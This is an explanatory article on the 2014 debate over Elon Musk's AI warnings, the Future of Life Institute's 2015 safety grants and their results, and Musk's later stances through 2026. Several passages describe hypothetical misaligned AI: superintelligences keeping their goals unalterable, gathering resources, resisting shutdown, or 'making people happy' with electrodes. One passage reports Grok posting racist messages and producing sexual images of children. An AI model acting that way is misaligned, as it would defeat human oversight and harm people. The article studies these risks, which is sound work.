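In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks also argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, and that deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, doesn't supply any. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It detects the sound of grit rattling in its suction system and circles over the spot until the noise dies down, but it doesn't know that humans exist or that it is cleaning their houses.

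Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in December that the doomsayers were confusing intelligence with autonomy. University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him comparing their fear to the idea that a calculator might start making its own calculations. The psychologist Steven Pinker, commenting on Lanier's talk, wrote that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

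These are good objections to the idea of AI as a demon, but they mostly don't address Bostrom's argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, explained why on 18 November in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. MIRI welcomed Pinker's agreement with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. It didn't expect a despot but worried about instrumental convergence. The article quoted MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

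Brooks's Roomba example arguably supports MIRI's argument. A Roomba has no malice towards people because it doesn't know about them, and they are safe from it because it's a small vacuum cleaner.

Etzioni's calculator example is harder to answer, because a machine with no goals wouldn't seek resources or resist anyone. He was right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring autonomy. But developers have since added autonomy on purpose, and companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their autonomy doesn't settle whether they pursue fixed goals as doggedly as the machines Bostrom imagined.

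Another commenter on Edge, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable, which he considered selfish. MIRI replied with Bostrom's point that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal. Kelly had also written that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI's counterexample was the trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. That example shows how quickly software can do damage, but not that software would resist correction.

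LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, trusted the people building AI to keep it safe. City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him as saying that "we would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat. His remark comes close to directly denying the demon story, in which the summoner is overconfident rather than stupid. Digital Trends reported that in 2023 LeCun was still calling the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", which is the same objection Pinker made.

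### How far away it was

Almost all the critics thought superintelligence was remote. Brooks expected that a malevolent AI would take "most likely, centuries". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. He pointed out that people had been flying for over a century before anyone got a winged machine to land on a branch as birds do. Etzioni noted that no program could pass a science test for fourth-graders. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, granted that Musk and Hawking had a point but put the threat many decades off.

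The best-known version came in February 2015 from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now.

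MIRI had already answered much of this. The physicist Lee Smolin had written on Edge that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady doubling of what fits on a computer chip. MIRI's author replied that he and his colleagues didn't think AI progress was exponential or that human-level AI was about 20 years away. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He and Bostrom expected it later than the respondents did. They wanted people to start early because they thought the safety problem would take several decades to solve, whereas Ng's joke assumes that the work can wait until the problem appears.

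The timetable of "close to exponential" progress and ten years at most was Musk's own, so critics who attacked his dates did not address Bostrom's argument. Etzioni later disputed Bostrom's use of expert surveys, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that Etzioni, too, wasn't addressing the reason Bostrom's book had made an impact.

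Russell, who joined the Edge discussion later in November, challenged Brooks's confidence. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the time between an expert calling something impossible and someone discovering how to do it may sometimes be hours rather than centuries.

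Russell's example is a strong reply to anyone who is certain, but it doesn't show that AI was near. Szilard had his idea in a day and then waited more than five years for the experiment that convinced him it would work. Russell also chose a case in which the expert turned out to be wrong, and he conceded that none of it proved AI would end the world. Brooks had undercut himself more seriously. He cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which also applied to his own estimate of "centuries".

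No one has yet built the kind of AI Musk feared, but the guesses that it would take centuries now look too long. By 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, so Etzioni's example of fourth-grade science no longer supports his point. Brooks's doubts about AI's physical abilities have held up better. He had said a dangerous AI would need hands or tools that could outdo people's, and in November 2026 Robohub reported that the new AI100 report still listed embodied AI, which acts through a physical machine, as an open grand challenge.

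### Whether it was the wrong thing to worry about

Lanier's own objection in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) was the oddest, because he proposed that the biggest threat from AI comes from AI not existing. He liked the algorithms but disliked the story that they were turning into a superior form of life, which he compared to a religion that enriches its priests. Translation programs, for instance, match phrases from the work of millions of human translators. If people call the program intelligent, they forget the translators, who then go unpaid.

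On the danger to life, he asked his audience to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He argued that the drones are the problem, whether teenagers or an AI sends them, and that talk of runaway AI distracts people from the hard political job of controlling such weapons.

MIRI's author answered that this is like saying humans rule the planet because of their bodies rather than their intelligence. Lanier is surely right about the drones, since anybody can launch one. But a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had thought to ban, and then it would matter a great deal what was behind them. Lanier also slightly misstated Musk's position, summing up his and Hawking's view as "They must be stopped" when Musk had asked for some oversight three weeks earlier. Lanier's complaint about unpaid work doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it has become more pressing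 now that chatbots learn from the writing of far more people than just translators.

Others had different priorities. The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that people would probably pollute the Earth beyond repair before AI worked. Ng worried more about jobs. Etzioni worried that if fear led people to hold AI back, they might lose advances that would save lives. He called such fears "unjustified", but his warning is much weaker if they are justified.

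## January 2015 to 2026: the $10 million donation and later uses of the warning

On the first weekend of January 2015, Musk joined Bostrom, DeepMind's three founders and dozens of other researchers at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had launched in 2014. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the group's tax filings, shows that it took in only $201,329 in 2014 and spent $22,410. Ten days after the conference ended, Musk promised FLI $10 million.

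### The conference and the open letter

The conference was meant to identify research that would bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. The programme links to slides from most speakers but to nothing from Musk, and his remarks there have stayed private.

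Musk spoke alongside Bostrom and Tallinn in the Sunday session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that might occur if AI systems repeatedly improved themselves. The organisers had saved several questions for that session, including whether machines would have goals, which Brooks, Pinker and MIRI had debated in November.

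The conference also led to an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 researchers had signed it, and thousands more signed later. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very different in tone from Musk's tweet. It starts with the field's successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or nuclear weapons.

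The mild wording helps to explain who signed. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both dismissed fears like Musk's, signed the letter alongside Musk, Bostrom and Hawking. Somebody who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want a self-driving car to do what its makers intended. But the sentence about AI doing what we want also describes Bostrom's control problem if the AI is a superintelligence. The letter is good evidence that leading researchers thought this work worthwhile, but it only weakly suggests that they shared Musk's view of the danger.

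### The pledge

On 15 January, Musk responded to the letter by committing $10 million to research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, adding that he was making the commitment because he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

That can't be the whole reason, because he had been warning about AI in public for seven months and had signed the letter himself. More likely, the conference gave him something to fund, since he hadn't been able to suggest a remedy the previous June.

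Researchers anywhere in the world could apply. CSER (2015) explained that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

### What the first grants paid for

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2015 Annual Report* (2016). On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015).

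Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that had recently made AI risk a priority. FLI had set aside $6 million of Musk's donation for this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to turn down good proposals. The extra money also let FLI get around a condition that it spend Musk's money in equal parts over three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's part, so FLI could not use up its budget if it funded any short projects.

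The largest grant, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of the money and went to Bostrom for a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. The centre brought together his institute and CSER, which Musk advised. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom said there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk "characteristically" had decided to do something about it. A review panel chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff sat in on the panel's final meeting, thought it had judged the proposals on quality, although the grant could look like a favour to Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended.

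The other grants were much smaller. Stuart Russell received $342,727 for work on giving machines the right values. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

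A few projects addressed the problem in Musk's spam filter story, where a machine pursues its goal in a way its makers never considered. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises them. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to design systems that notice when they meet something their designers didn't foresee. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the action with the highest score. It would also ask people for help.

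Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want from what they do. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. A program built on that assumption might infer that somebody who put off writing an essay didn't want it written. Evans planned to develop methods that would allow for procrastination and impulse.

Only two of the 37 project titles mention superintelligence. One project, at MIRI, received $250,000 to study how to align a superintelligence with human interests. For the other, Seth Baum, a risk researcher, received $100,000 to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate how likely each step was. Musk feared superintelligence, but his donation mostly funded research on more ordinary AI systems. Some of that research might also apply to more powerful systems, but Open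 Philanthropy thought it was too early to say which.

### What came of the research

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published a mixed assessment. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and it might have funded nine others itself. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy hadn't evaluated the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgments.

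It had also grown more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant and then carry on as before. This is a real risk for a programme whose aim, making AI "robust and beneficial", could cover much of computer science.

The grants were also small. Many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this drove away some strong applicants and left deep learning under-represented. In hindsight that was probably the programme's biggest gap, because today's leading AI systems are built on deep learning. Only one project on the list mentions a deep network in its title, a $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong.

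The money may have mattered more for making the subject respectable. Open Philanthropy believed the grants had prompted researchers in related fields to consider working on safety, though it couldn't say how many. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell urged the foundation to use language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals.

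### How much of the $10 million FLI received

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. In July 2018 it awarded $2 million of Musk's money to ten more projects. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, wrote that both rounds were part of his original pledge. Competition was stronger than in 2015, with 181 teams asking for $47 million, according to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

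This round was closer to what Musk feared, because it dealt only with artificial general intelligence. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 for a mathematical study of the control problem. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what might persuade competing developers to keep to a safety agreement.

After subtracting Open Philanthropy's share, the two rounds of grants account for between $7 million and $8 million of Musk's pledge. FLI's 2015 report gives the first round's total as $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the figure at $6.5 million. Some grants may have shrunk or fallen through.

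The tax filings don't show what happened to the rest. FLI took in $10.4 million in contributions from 2015 to 2018, but that figure combines all its donors. Some money may also never have passed through its books. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, while its tax filing for that year shows expenses of $1.7 million, probably because FLI made its grants through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor recommends payments.

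Musk's foundation made at least one later gift to FLI, of $4 million, which Fortune (2022) reported in a story about his giving the year before. If this was the last of the 2015 pledge, he gave more than he had promised, but Fortune didn't link the gift to the pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* credits Musk with funding the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety but gives no total. FLI's largest donor by far is now Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer who made a very large gift in 2021. FLI also refuses money from companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, presumably including Musk's own.

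### "Robot uprising"

The day after the pledge, The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. The article was more careful than its headline. It quoted Bostrom on the control problem and explained that FLI didn't want to halt AI research. It also gave one of Bostrom's examples, which involves no uprising. A superintelligence is ordered to make people happy and obeys by putting electrodes in their brains.

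The press covered the July grants in a similar way. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the studies would keep AI from becoming like Skynet, the military network in *Terminator*. Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects* (2015) said they would stop an AI from taking over the world, and quoted the "nukes" tweet. Even the Oxford school that housed Bostrom's institute posted a report titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

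Fortune (2015) was an exception, telling readers that the disasters Musk had in mind weren't the usual Hollywood ones. FLI had tried to make the same point. A new *Terminator* film opened that week, and Tegmark said in the announcement that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

The July headlines reflected Musk's reputation more than the content of the grants. Readers of the stories would hardly have guessed that the money also paid for a study of AI's economic effects and a project on making robots explain their decisions. But the reporters hadn't invented the link to *Terminator*. Musk had used the film to explain his worry on television, and without that worry there would have been no grants.

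### OpenAI and the 2018 restatement

In December 2015, five months after the first grants, Musk helped found OpenAI with Sam Altman and a group of researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference while he worked at Google. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its founders said it would develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to make money for investors.

FLI's grants paid people to study how to make AI safe, whereas OpenAI responded to the danger by setting out to build powerful AI itself. That makes sense if the main danger is that one company, such as Google, controls the technology, but much less sense if it is a machine that nobody can control, because another strong laboratory would probably lead to such a machine sooner.

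Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The next month, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he said that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", whereas in 2014 he had said "potentially more dangerous".

Musk now used the comparison to make an argument, which he hadn't done in 2014. Nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, he said, so why did AI have no regulatory oversight? The question is reasonable, but the case for oversight doesn't depend on AI being more dangerous than warheads, since governments regulate many less dangerous things. The stronger wording also went beyond the evidence, since superintelligence was as hypothetical in 2018 as in 2014.

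### xAI and the charge of inconsistency

In March 2023 Musk signed an FLI letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. That month he also registered an AI company, xAI, which he announced in July.

At xAI's launch, Musk explained why he was building the technology he had warned about. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He planned to make the AI extremely curious, on the theory that it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.

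The first part of this reply is reasonable, because if others will build AI regardless, a worried person might do more good by taking part than by staying out. But every laboratory can say the same about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they will all develop AI faster. Musk's donation had paid for Han's study of this kind of race.

The second part is weaker. A machine with the goal of understanding the universe would have the same reasons as Bostrom's pi machine to gather computers and to stop people from switching it off. Even if it found humans interesting, it might experiment on them, as biologists do on mice.

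The charge came up again in April 2026, when Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Axios, he argued that the only way to prevent AI from "killing us all" was to keep people who want to profit from it from controlling it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, but he didn't have to explain further. SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which limited what Musk could say about it.

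When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. By that reasoning, xAI, which also seeks profit, isn't safe either. He could have avoided this implication by arguing that profit is one risk among several and that xAI manages it better than OpenAI does. Musk was also asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's limits and safety tests. He replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes similar documents and calls them model cards.

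Axios also pointed out that nobody at the trial had yet mentioned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and produced sexual images of children. These failures are far less serious than human extinction, but they count against the idea that Musk's companies are unusually careful.

In August, Musk was still defending the decision to build AI. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, was unimpressed by his latest argument that his company had to build powerful AI before others did.

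### "12 years ago"

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of more powerful AI. In 2015 he had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the panel that reviewed applications for Musk's grants.

Musk wrote that Amodei was right and pointed to his own old warning, according to *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) from Colombia's Semana. He replied to his 2014 tweet with the words "12 years ago", according to *马斯克再次提醒：AI比核武器更危险* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

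Musk's support for a slowdown is consistent with what he said in 2023. He had called a pause unrealistic, and it becomes more realistic when the head of a leading rival asks for one. His support would mean more if his own company also slowed down.

By replying to the original tweet, Musk also brought back the word "potentially", which he had dropped in 2018. Semana omitted it and misquoted the August 2014 post as calling artificial general intelligence a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons, probably because it confused two of his posts.

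*اے آئی کا بڑھتا خطرہ* (2026), from Pakistan's Express News, adds that Musk said he had been thinking about AI safety since before 2014. His investment in DeepMind supports this claim.
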